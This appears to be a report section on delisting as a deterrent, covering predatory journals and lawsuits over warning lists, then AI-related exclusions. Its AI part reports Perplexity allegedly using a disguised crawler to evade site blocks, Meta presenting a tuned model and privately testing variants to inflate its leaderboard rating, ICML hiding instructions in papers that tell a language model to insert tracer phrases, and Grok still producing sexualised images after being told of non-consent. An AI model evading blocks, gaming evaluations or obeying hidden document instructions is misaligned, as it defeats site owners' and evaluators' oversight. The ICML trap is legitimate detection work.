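In Meho's data, mutual citation grew as the use of delisted journals fell, which fits the idea that universities replaced one method with the other. But he chose the universities because their publishing looked abnormal, and most of them had never relied on delisted journals as heavily as KL and Saveetha. They might have taken up mutual citation even if no journals had been delisted, because it worked.

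### What makes displacement large?

Displacement is largest when it is easy to come back. A hijacker needs only a web address and a copied site. In 2020 Scopus removed 112 articles from one counterfeit journal, and within days another fake article from it was in the database, according to Retraction Watch's *How did content from a hijacked journal end up* (2020). Such a quick return shortens T, the length of the penalty in the deterrence condition, from two years to a few days. Large publishers can sometimes shut down a clone quickly, as Springer Nature did with a copy of its *Journal of Academic Ethics*, but Abalkina says domain registrars often won't act without a court order. The publisher of a journal like IJERPH can't abandon the journal's name as easily, because the name is worth money.

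Authors who lose one journal can also move to a similar one. Nearly half (46.92%) of Ukrainian papers in economics and finance appeared in journals that Scopus later delisted, so a Ukrainian economist who lost one such journal could easily find another. Authors with demanding co-authors seem to have less use for these journals. Only 18.4% of the Ukrainian papers in delisted journals had a foreign co-author, while 33.6% came from a single institution, although these figures do not account for how common each type of paper was overall.

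The way employers and governments judge researchers probably matters most, because it creates the demand for these journals. Ukrainian assessors counted indexed papers without checking whether Scopus had since dropped the journal, and a doctorate brought a lifelong salary supplement. Authors therefore kept credit for their papers in a dropped journal and still had reason to find another. Belarus and Hungary had the lowest shares of papers in delisted journals among the seven Eastern European countries that Nazarovets compared, and Belarus gave authors no extra reward for Scopus articles. Seven countries are too few to show whether rewards explain the difference, and Nazarovets thinks that other factors also played a part.

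Kazakhstan responded to its problem by recommending additional approved lists and setting a threshold based on Scopus's own citation measure, but some suspect journals rank in the top quarter by that measure and pass. Orduña-Malea argues that fake journals will persist for as long as authors feel compelled to publish, whatever list-keepers do. The fall in Kazakhstan after 2016 suggests this is too pessimistic, because Scopus removed enough journals at once to make a visible difference while the publication requirement was still in force.

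Nazarovets proposes that assessors stop giving papers in questionable journals the same weight as papers in reputable ones. This would make authors more careful about where they publish, but it would also hurt those who had submitted in good faith, as deleting a journal's old articles from an index does.

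## What legal and political pressure do list-keepers face?

A publisher that can't evade a list can try to have its entry removed or the whole list closed. Publishers tried both with Jeffrey Beall's warning list, which he ran alone on a blog.

### The campaign against Beall

In February 2013 a lawyer for the Canadian Center of Science and Education, whose open-access journals charged fees of several hundred dollars, wrote to Beall. The lawyer called the listing defamation and asked him to remove the publisher's name immediately, according to an Inside Higher Ed account quoted in *Another Publisher Has Serious Problems with a Blog Post* (Price, 2013). Later that month Beall announced an appeals process with a panel of researchers, editors and publishers.

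Librarians had reason to take such letters seriously, because Edwin Mellen Press, an academic publisher, was then suing McMaster University in Canada and one of its librarians over a critical blog post. The press dropped that suit in March 2013 after librarians protested.

OMICS went further that May. It demanded $1 billion from Beall, plus $10,000 to cover the cost of its letter, and threatened criminal charges in India that could bring up to three years in prison. It also wanted him to write to *Nature* and the *New York Times*, which had mentioned the company in articles about his list. Its lawyer said it would go to court whether or not Beall complied. The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that this gave Beall no reason to comply, and that a company already set on suing had little reason to send a long warning first.

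Readers of that article disagreed about whether OMICS had a valid complaint. One objected that Beall never stated which of his criteria each publisher had broken, so a publisher had no specific charge to answer. Another replied that Beall's blog posts did give details. He had described OMICS inviting authors to submit papers without mentioning a fee, then billing them after a quick acceptance. A US court later found that OMICS had hidden its fees in much the same way.

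Neither the Canadian publisher nor OMICS appears to have sued Beall. Other publishers instead pressured his employer, the University of Colorado Denver, by bombarding selected officials with e-mails, according to Science Chronicle's (2017) summary of Beall's own account.

Frontiers, a publisher Beall listed in 2015, was the most persistent in pressing his university. That December, its executive editor, Frederick Fenter, flew from Switzerland to Denver to urge the university's leaders to punish Beall. About a year later, after continued pressure, the university opened a research misconduct case against him, and he deleted the list almost immediately, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education article quoted on downes.ca.

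The people involved disagree about why Beall closed his list. In January 2017 the university said the decision was Beall's, according to Science Chronicle's *Will we see Jeffrey Beall's predatory journal list in a new avatar?* (2017). That June, in *What I learned from predatory publishers*, Beall wrote that he had acted under "intense pressure" from the university and in fear for his job. A university spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that the university disagreed. In *Open access, power, and privilege*, Beall's direct supervisor also called parts of his article inaccurate.

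These accounts can be reconciled. The university may never have told Beall to delete anything, but a misconduct case over the list would have given him a strong reason to delete it. The timing supports Beall's account. Neither witness is neutral, since the supervisor worked for the university and Beall was defending his own conduct.

Frontiers attacked Beall's list by persuading his employer to investigate him. This is cheaper than a defamation suit, and Frontiers did not have to prove to a judge that its listing was false.

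### A study that relied on the list

The pressure continued after the list closed. In February 2021 *Scientometrics* published a paper by Vít Macháček and Martin Srholec, two economists in Prague, that used Beall's list to compare how often researchers in different countries published in predatory journals covered by Scopus. *Nature* reported the findings the next day. In May Fenter wrote to the editor of *Scientometrics*, Wolfgang Glänzel, demanding that he retract the paper immediately. Fenter called the list "biased, unreliable, unvalidated, and unavailable", according to Retraction Watch.

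The economists replied that many respected journals had published studies using the list in the same way, including three papers in *Scientometrics* itself. Glänzel sent the paper to new reviewers, who criticised it severely. He retracted it in September over the authors' objections. In the notice he wrote that the paper drew unjustified conclusions about some regions and that the regression lacked a control group of journals known to be sound. He also complained that it covered only four languages.

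Some of this criticism is fair. Beall judged publishers unevenly across countries, so a map of where authors use his listed journals partly reflects his own judgements. But the language objection seems to be a misreading. As a reader pointed out, the four languages were those spoken in the authors' countries, not those of the articles.

Retraction is harder to justify as a remedy. Ismael Rafols, a member of the editorial board, said that under the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics an editor should retract a paper only if its errors make the findings unreliable, and that nobody had shown this. Cassidy Sugimoto, president of the main professional society in the field, said that private interests had overridden scientific standards.

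Another journal, *Quantitative Science Studies*, published a version of the paper in which the authors state that Glänzel retracted the original after pressure from Frontiers. Frontiers might have done better to leave the paper alone, because according to a reader's comment, the study had found that Frontiers was unlike the other publishers on the list.

### Why American courts protect ratings

If Frontiers or OMICS had sued Beall in the United States, the case would have depended on whether his listing stated a fact or an opinion. In the leading case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a high-school wrestling coach sued a newspaper over a column suggesting that he had lied under oath. The Supreme Court ruled that calling a statement an opinion does not automatically protect it, because "in my opinion Jones is a liar" still implies a fact that a court can check. But on matters of public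 concern, a plaintiff can't win a defamation suit over a statement that nobody could prove false.

Lower courts have used this distinction to protect ratings. In *ZL Technologies v. Gartner*, a software company sued the research firm Gartner, which had listed it among the "niche players" in a chart that many corporate buyers consult. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2010, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Gartner's analysts had weighed qualities such as a company's vision and its ability to deliver, and no evidence could prove the placement true or false.

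*Search King v. Google* (2003) is closer to a delisting. Google's PageRank scored web pages by the links pointing to them, much as an impact factor counts citations. Search King sold advertising links on highly ranked sites, and it sued when Google cut its score. The court in Oklahoma accepted that Google had lowered the score deliberately. But it treated the score as Google's opinion of a site's importance, and it dismissed the claim that Google had wrongfully interfered with Search King's contracts.

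Most of what Clarivate publishes would probably fare well under these rules. When it removes a journal, it states that the journal fails its quality criteria, which is largely a judgement. When it suppresses an impact factor, it publishes citation shares, which are factual claims backed by data it can produce in court. It does not say that an editor coerced authors or traded citations, which would be a factual claim about a person's conduct and the hardest for Clarivate to prove.

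Beall was more exposed to defamation claims. He called his publishers "potential, possible, or probable" predators, but after *Milkovich* a hedge gives little protection if the word still implies fraud. The reader who complained that Beall gave no specific allegations had identified a legal weakness as well as an unfair practice. Courts are more willing to protect an opinion when the writer sets out the facts behind it, because readers can then judge for themselves. An unexplained listing may suggest that the list-keeper knows something worse. Publishing the facts also carries a legal risk, however, because the list-keeper might get some of them wrong.

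No journal appears to have won a court ruling against Clarivate or Elsevier over its removal from an index. MDPI appealed Clarivate's removal of the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* and lost, but does not seem to have sued. A publisher that wants its other journals to stay in the index has good reason not to sue the company that runs it.

Defending a lawsuit can take years, even for the side that wins. Global Plasma Solutions, which makes air purifiers, sued Elsevier for $1 billion in 2022 after Elsevier declined to retract a study of its technology. A judge ended the case in October 2026 because the company's evidence was too weak to take to trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Federal U.S. judge tosses $1 billion defamation lawsuit against Elsevier* (2026). The dispute concerned a scientific paper, not a list, but a list-keeper could face the same wait.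 Unlike Elsevier, a librarian with a blog probably could not pay lawyers for four years.

The protection is also weaker abroad. In England, for example, a defendant who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it. Since 2010 a federal law has stopped American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards, so a list-keeper whose assets are all in the United States has less to fear from foreign suits. The law would not have helped Beall if he had travelled to a country where he faced criminal charges.

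### The US government against OMICS

In August 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued OMICS, two related firms and their owner, Srinubabu Gedela. According to Grant's *US Gov't Takes On Predatory Publishers*, it was the agency's first case against a predatory publisher.

The FTC had to show that OMICS had made claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It didn't have to show that the journals were predatory or prove intent, which Clarivate also avoids having to prove.

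In *Federal Trade Commission vs. OMICS Group Inc* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada set out the evidence about OMICS's journals. OMICS advertised up to 50,000 expert editors and reviewers, but it could name only 14,598 editors and could show that 380 of them had agreed to serve. Only 49% of its 69,000 articles had any record of review. In 2016 one of its journals accepted a deliberately unintelligible article, full of invented words, from a journalist at the *Ottawa Citizen* and published it unedited.

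Other claims were easier to disprove because reputable list-keepers had kept OMICS out. The company advertised high impact factors that it had calculated itself from Google Scholar searches. It also claimed that its journals were in Medline and PubMed Central, two US government databases, and later admitted that none were. The National Library of Medicine had refused to index them and had asked the company to stop claiming otherwise. The approved lists had not stopped OMICS from finding customers, but they gave the FTC facts that a court could check, which were much easier to prove than an accusation of poor quality would have been.

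On 29 March 2019 the judge ruled for the FTC without a trial because OMICS had offered no evidence that raised a real dispute. She ordered the defendants to pay $50.1 million, nearly all of the roughly $50.7 million the companies had taken in between August 2011 and July 2017. She also ordered them to describe their journals and fees honestly and to get researchers' consent before listing them as editors or speakers, according to Physics Today's *Academic publisher fined $50 million for deceptive practices* (2019).

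Gedela had filed papers to dissolve all three companies in mid-2017. The judge still held him personally liable and found no reason why dissolution should protect the companies. His lawyer complained that the court had denied OMICS a trial and said that the company had sought $3.1 billion from the FTC, according to Science Chronicle's *Hyderabad-based OMICS fined $50 million for 'unfair, deceptive business practices'* (2019).

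In *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment against OMICS by two votes to one. All three judges agreed that OMICS had deceived its customers, but they disagreed about the revenue from its conferences. The FTC's expert had found that 60 of 100 conference advertisements listed organisers or participants who had not agreed to take part. The majority let the FTC count all the conference revenue, since the events belonged to a single deceptive scheme and OMICS had offered no evidence that any of them were honest. The dissenting judge thought the FTC should have produced a better estimate first, because 40% of the advertisements in its sample contained no such false claim.

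The order was hard to enforce because Gedela's businesses were based in India. In April 2019, FTC staff were still looking for American bank accounts connected to them. It is unclear how much the FTC has collected. The agency also planned to tell hotels that hosted OMICS conferences that they were helping the company break a court order.

After a preliminary order in September 2017, OMICS kept sending invitations that did not mention fees. It was still publishing journals and running conferences in April 2019. In 2020 it removed its name from hundreds of journal websites, and by 2021 more than 80% of the 737 journals on its own site carried other brands.

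The number of articles published under the OMICS name fell by 40% in the two years after the FTC sued, so the case probably hurt the business. Some of that fall may only reflect the change of brands, but output also fell by almost half in the OMICS medical journals that Watson and Zhang followed, which had stayed on the company's website.

For other predatory publishers, the chance of facing such a case was small. Beall's list had 1,155 publishers in January 2017, and the FTC had sued one of them. If every publisher ran an equal risk and stood to lose as much as OMICS, the expected loss would be

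$50.1 million ÷ 1,155 ≈ $43,000

This is very small compared with $50 million of revenue. The FTC pursued one of the largest publishers, so the risk was higher for companies like OMICS and close to zero for small ones.

The law has since become less favourable to the FTC. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the provision behind the OMICS award does not allow courts to order such payments, according to SCOTUSblog's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. OMICS had not raised this argument in its appeal and so lost the right to use it. The appeals court later refused to reopen an older award in light of the new ruling, according to Public Citizen's *9th Circuit*, a post on the consumer group's legal blog. The OMICS judgment therefore probably stands. In a similar case today, the FTC could still get an order to stop the deception, but would have to go through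 a slower administrative process before recovering the money.

### When a government keeps the list

A public list-keeper has more money and legal protection than Beall had, but its mistakes affect a whole country's universities. In 2017 India's university regulator, the University Grants Commission, published a list of approved journals for use in hiring and promotion. Universities had nominated many of the titles. A team led by Bhushan Patwardhan, who also served as the commission's vice-chairman, checked about 1,000 of the nominated journals that were in neither Scopus nor Web of Science, and reported in 2018 that nearly nine in ten could be of low quality.

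The commission removed 4,305 journals that May, including *The Lancet Public Health*, a respected medical journal. That famous mistake is little evidence of how many of the other 4,304 removals were wrong, but it gave critics an easy reason to distrust them all.

A stricter list followed in 2019, but the commission scrapped it too in February 2025. It cited complaints that its decisions were slow, opaque and too centralised, and told universities to judge journals themselves using a set of suggested criteria. Some universities may do so, but others may find it easier to count papers in Scopus or Web of Science, which would move the decision from a public list-keeper to a private one.

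Finland has kept its list but uses it differently. Panels of Finnish scholars in its Publication Forum rate journals from 0 to 3. The forum lowered more than 270 MDPI and Frontiers journals to 0 from the start of 2025, objecting to publishers that try to maximise the number of papers while spending as little time as possible on editing and review. Researchers can still publish in these journals, but their universities earn very little government funding for the articles.

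Frontiers had pressed Beall's employer until it investigated him, but its objections did not stop the Finnish downgrade. A panel system has no single person whose job a publisher can threaten, and the Finnish forum had the support of the country's universities. The weakness of the downgrade is that the forum judged two publishers largely by their business model. A careful journal at either publisher would lose its rating along with the others, and its editors could do little to regain it, since they don't control how their publisher makes money.

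### The anonymous alternative

A list-keeper can also avoid pressure by staying anonymous. The website predatoryreports.org lists journals and publishers as predatory but does not disclose who runs it. It is easily confused with Predatory Reports, a separate warning list sold by the American company Cabells.

Anonymity would have protected Beall from his employer, but it removes the reasons to trust a list. The anonymous site Predatoryreports.org has been accused of seeking payment from publishers. The allegation is unproven and hard to settle because the site has no known owner to question and no accounts to inspect. Anonymity also leaves a wrongly listed journal with nobody to sue.

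If a list-keeper sold removals, its list would stop deterring bad conduct, because a dishonest publisher could pay and carry on as before. An honest publisher would also have to pay for a removal it already deserved. Even a list-keeper whose judgements are sound therefore benefits from having a known owner and a ban on taking money from listed organisations.

### What would have protected Beall?

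Beall already had some of the usual safeguards. He published his criteria, and after the first legal letter he offered appeals. He could have improved both by stating which criteria each publisher had broken, with the evidence. This would have given honest publishers something specific to correct and a court the facts behind his opinion.

Appeals can also make a list a better deterrent, although they free some of the guilty. In the invented example from the first section, with a 20% chance of listing for a cheat and 5% for an honest journal, the expected loss from cheating was 15% of $6.4 million, just below the $1 million gain. Suppose that an appeal now clears 80% of the honest journals and 10% of the cheats. The two chances fall to 1% and 18%, and the expected loss becomes

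(0.18 − 0.01) × $6.4 million ≈ $1.09 million

In this example, journals no longer gain by cheating. The list-keeper is four times as likely to list a cheat as an honest journal, so appeals help only if they are more than four times as likely to clear an honest journal as a cheat. An appeals panel that gives in to whoever complains loudest would make the list worse.

Notifying publishers before listing a journal works similarly, because a publisher can point out an innocent cause, as one did to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library. But notice also gives publishers time to lobby. Asking them for data, as Clarivate does in appeals over suppression, makes it harder for them to win by persistence alone.

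None of this would have saved Beall's list, because Frontiers did not need to win an argument about his criteria. He needed an employer that would refuse to investigate him for publishing his opinions, or a separate organisation that owned the list and could pay for lawyers. One model is Cabells, which funds its list by selling subscriptions. It is harder to pressure than a single librarian, but many researchers can't see its list because their libraries don't subscribe.

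Elsevier has ample funds and a legal department, but it also publishes journals that compete with those it evaluates for Scopus. A rival publisher whose journal is removed can suspect a commercial motive even when the decision is sound. Elsevier could address that suspicion by letting people outside the company decide removals and publish their reasons.

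## What happened when AI companies or AI users were excluded?

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of approved bots. Few exclusions in the AI industry resemble a journal's delisting so closely. Cloudflare also had a conflict of interest similar to Elsevier's, because it sells tools for controlling the bots it judges.

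### Cloudflare and Perplexity

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, for example to build a search engine's index. Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it and still get the page.

Cloudflare can partly enforce the request, because visits to its customers' sites pass through its network and it can block them. It keeps a list of "verified bots", which its default blocking rules have traditionally let through. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026) requires these bots to identify themselves honestly and obey robots.txt, and Cloudflare removes those that don't. Because Cloudflare both keeps the list and controls access, a removal can take effect at once, without a university or anyone else having to consult the list.

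Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the test behind the decision in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers. Cloudflare's engineers bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots from them in the same two ways. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still gave details of their content. The engineers traced requests to a program that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses that Perplexity had not published.

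The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when robots.txt allowed the visit but Cloudflare showed it a block page.

Cloudflare estimated that the disguised program made 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. On those figures, the disguised program made between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's requests.

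Perplexity denied it. A spokesman called the post a "sales pitch" and said that the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. The company later said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser company, for Perplexity's. Perplexity put its use of BrowserBase at under 50,000 requests a day, according to Wright (2026), in *Verify PerplexityBot IP Addresses*. That would be at most 0.25% of its declared traffic.

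Perplexity also argued that its assistant should not have to follow rules written for crawlers, because it fetches a page only when a user asks a question (Montti, *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*). That description covers only part of Perplexity's business, since one of its two declared crawlers builds a standing index. But it fits Cloudflare's test, in which the engineers asked about each site by name. Perplexity states in its documentation that its user-triggered fetcher "generally ignores robots.txt rules".

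The two companies therefore disagree less about robots.txt than about the disguise. A user's question might justify reading a page that robots.txt puts off limits, but not posing as Chrome after the owner had blocked Perplexity by name. ChatGPT's fetcher stopped even though it also acts for a user.

Outsiders can't settle who sent the disguised requests. Perplexity said Cloudflare had not shared enough of its method for anyone to reproduce the finding. Wright notes that in June 2024 developer Robb Knight had reported that Perplexity was reading his sites under a generic browser name after he had blocked it. His report makes Cloudflare's charge more believable but doesn't confirm the scale.

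Cloudflare also stood to gain from worry about bad bots, because it sells protection from them. A month before the delisting, it had begun to let customers block AI crawlers or charge them for access, and in its post accusing Perplexity it told readers which Cloudflare rule would protect them. This incentive is a reason to want the raw data published, but it doesn't show that the finding was wrong.

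### What followed for Perplexity

Corral and colleagues predicted that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once they published. If the fake Chrome browser later disappeared, the traffic alone would not show whether Perplexity had stopped or found a better disguise.

Perplexity's published practices changed little. Wright found in August 2026 that the company still declared only 32 network addresses and had not revised its main list since February 2025. OpenAI declared about 1,900 and Anthropic 1,091. Wright's page promotes a checking tool and is not a strong source, but the lists are public, so anyone can check the counts.

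Perplexity also resisted identifying itself to Amazon. Its Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users, and Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, three months after the delisting, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

An appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. The judges limited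 the ruling to that law and its Californian equivalent and left other claims open. For now, websites that want to keep out such assistants must rely more on technical blocks and lists like Cloudflare's.

Blocking may also push a company to get the same content elsewhere. Reddit is suing Perplexity and the scraping firm SerpApi, which it accuses of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit planted a test post, and Perplexity's answers reproduced it within hours, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge let most of the case proceed in the summer of 2026. If Reddit is right, this is displacement, with Perplexity going to another supplier much as authors go to another journal. When Corral and colleagues blocked the disguised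 program, Perplexity answered from other websites in less detail, which is a milder form of displacement.

Other publishers have also sued Perplexity. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* were already in court when Cloudflare acted, according to Fortune (2025). Encyclopædia Britannica sued in September 2025, the *New York Times* sued that December, and CNN has also sued. Because litigation began before the delisting, its effect on Perplexity would be hard to separate from that of Cloudflare's action.

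No public figures show how much traffic or revenue Perplexity lost, but there is reason to think the delisting did it little harm. According to Wright, Cloudflare sites created after 1 July 2025 block AI crawlers by default, so Perplexity's rivals had trouble on those sites too. In the deterrence condition, s was small because being listed no longer helped much. Cloudflare's new defaults, in place since 15 September 2026, let search crawlers in but block agents that act for users from pages with advertisements. They therefore allow Perplexity's indexing crawler and block its user-triggered fetcher from those pages, regardless of the company's record.

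Perplexity may have regained its place among Cloudflare's verified bots. Wright cites reports from early 2026 that its standing was gradually recovering. Cloudflare's rules name Perplexity's user-triggered fetcher as an example of an AI assistant, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* includes both Perplexity crawlers, but neither document states whether they are verified.

Until 28 August 2026, a bot operator that applied to join Cloudflare's list could wait indefinitely with no record of the outcome, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). Cloudflare now shows applicants the status of their request and the reasons for its decision. Most warning lists of predatory journals still don't provide this information, which weakens the journals' incentive to reform, as it did for bot operators.

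### App stores and DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had a much clearer path to reinstatement in South Korea. In February 2025 it agreed to withdraw its chatbot from the country's app stores because the privacy regulator was concerned about how the app handled personal data. Existing users could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after its withdrawal.

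DeepSeek's is the clearest reform among the AI cases. The regulator said what was wrong, and DeepSeek could shorten the penalty by fixing it. But the regulator also had legal powers over the company, so DeepSeek may have changed because of those powers rather than the loss of downloads.

DeepSeek reacted differently in Italy. Its app disappeared from the Italian stores in late January 2025, after the privacy regulator asked what data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Leaving the stores did not put the technology out of reach in either country, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and other companies can offer them under their own names.

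A year later, Apple and Google came under pressure to remove Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Three US senators asked both stores on 9 January 2026 to remove the X and Grok apps. Neither store removed them, but Apple later told the senators that it had rejected an update to Grok and warned that it might remove the app, according to NBC News.

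X restricted the feature within days, first limiting image generation on the network to paying subscribers and then saying that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Apple's warning was only one of several reasons to act, because by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok (the Philippines followed that month) and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of people, even after telling it that the people had not consented.

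### Meta's entry on a public leaderboard

LMArena runs a public leaderboard of AI models. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. Developers quote their models' ratings in product launches, so a high rank is valuable to them in roughly the way a high impact factor is to a journal.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a rating that put it second on the LMArena leaderboard. The rated version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It changed its rules and added the public version, which came 32nd.

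Meta lost the prestige of second place, but LMArena did not ban the company, and we can't tell from Meta's later entries whether the episode made it more careful. The correction also did not address a subtler method, private testing. That month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study but defended private testing.

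Private testing can inflate a rating even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. Each rating is the true value plus random error with a standard deviation of σ. The largest of 27 such errors averages about 2σ, so the published rating will be too high by that much on average, even if every vote is honest. LMArena could remove this inflation by making developers publish every variant they test. Clarivate's thresholds leave a similar gap, because an editor can gain a good deal without crossing them.

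### Reviewers and authors who misused language models

Academic venues have also begun to penalise people who use AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has authors review one another's papers. In 2026 it divided reviewers into those who could use language models in limited ways and those who had agreed not to use them at all.

The organisers then hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told a language model to include two specific phrases in any review it wrote. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied out the answer would submit a review containing both phrases. The organisers checked the flagged reviews by hand, and in March 2026 they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, that were submitted by reviewers who had broken the promise.

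The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The chance of wrongly flagging an honest reviewer, q in the deterrence condition, was therefore close to zero. The chance of catching a cheat, p, is harder to judge, because a reviewer who rewrote the chatbot's answer or spotted the hidden text would have escaped detection. Now that researchers know about the trap, p will probably fall.

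The penalty was severe and immediate, but it also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong. It's too early to tell whether reviewers will behave better, since the conference has not yet run another round.

arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before peer review, announced a penalty of its own in May 2026. If a paper clearly shows that its authors did not check what a language model wrote, for example because it cites works that do not exist, arXiv bars them for a year. After that, they must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. This resembles a journal's removal from Web of Science, except that the penalty falls on the author, who can't escape by submitting to another journal but can still post papers on another site. Nobody appears to have measured whether invented references have become rarer on arXiv since.

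### Nikon's certificates

The case of the camera maker Nikon shows the effect of exclusion when the fault is technical. In August 2025, Nikon added support for C2PA, a standard for recording where an image came from, to its Z6III camera. The camera attaches a digital signature to each photograph, which other software can verify using a certificate. This helps people tell real photographs from AI-generated ones.

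Within weeks a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could be made to sign an image it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service in September and said it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. This stopped the false signatures but also took the proof of origin away from photographers who had used the feature honestly. Nikon was at fault and withdrew its own approval, so the case is closer to a product recall than to a punishment.

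### The US defence department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for refusing to drop a safety rule. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the defence department in July 2025. It relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion.

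In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

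The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, so the department relies on other companies to enforce the exclusion. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the government usually gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the results were opposite. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

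Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority in Washington accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. This is a fair worry for a buyer whose systems depend on a supplier's model, but the department could have dealt with much of it by buying from another supplier. The designation went further by restricting what its contractors could use, although a contractor's system might fail the department in the same way.

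Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic received his decision by e-mail the day after he made it, whereas Clarivate tells publishers about a suppression before it publishes the list. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

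The exclusion has not made Anthropic give up its two limits, perhaps partly because it could afford to lose the contract. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even if the whole $200 million had come in a single year, it would have been about 1.4% of that. Losing contractors' business would add to the cost, but there is no public figure for this.

Other developers had more to learn from the episode than Anthropic did. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Hegseth's deadline expired, and said the agreement limited surveillance and the use of force. The department may have objected more to how Anthropic set its limits than to the limits themselves, or it may have found OpenAI's limits easier to accept.

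*eLife* lost its impact factor because it would not give up its way of reviewing papers, and Anthropic's position is similar. Whoever keeps the list decides which norm a delisting enforces, and in Anthropic's case the government used delisting against the company for its restraint.

| Excluded party | Penalty | Did its conduct change? | Did its business shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Loss of verified status, and blocking by Cloudflare | No evidence of reform; it still ignores robots.txt for most user requests | No public figures |
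| DeepSeek, South Korea | App off the stores for about ten weeks | Yes | New downloads stopped for ten weeks; later effect unknown |
| DeepSeek, Italy | App off the stores | Not at first; it denied that European law applied | No public figures |
| xAI (Grok) | Warning from Apple; temporary blocks in three countries | Partly, under pressure from several sides | No public figures |
| Meta | Public version of its model ranked 32nd, not 2nd | No evidence either way | No evidence either way |
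| ICML reviewers | Rejection of 497 papers they had submitted | Too early to tell | Does not apply |
| Authors barred by arXiv | One-year ban | No evidence either way | Does not apply |
| Nikon | Revocation of its own certificates | Yes, the false signatures stopped | No public figures |
| Anthropic | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | No, it kept its limits | Lost Pentagon work, probably a small share of revenue |

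## Do certificates and public ratings change how AI companies behave?

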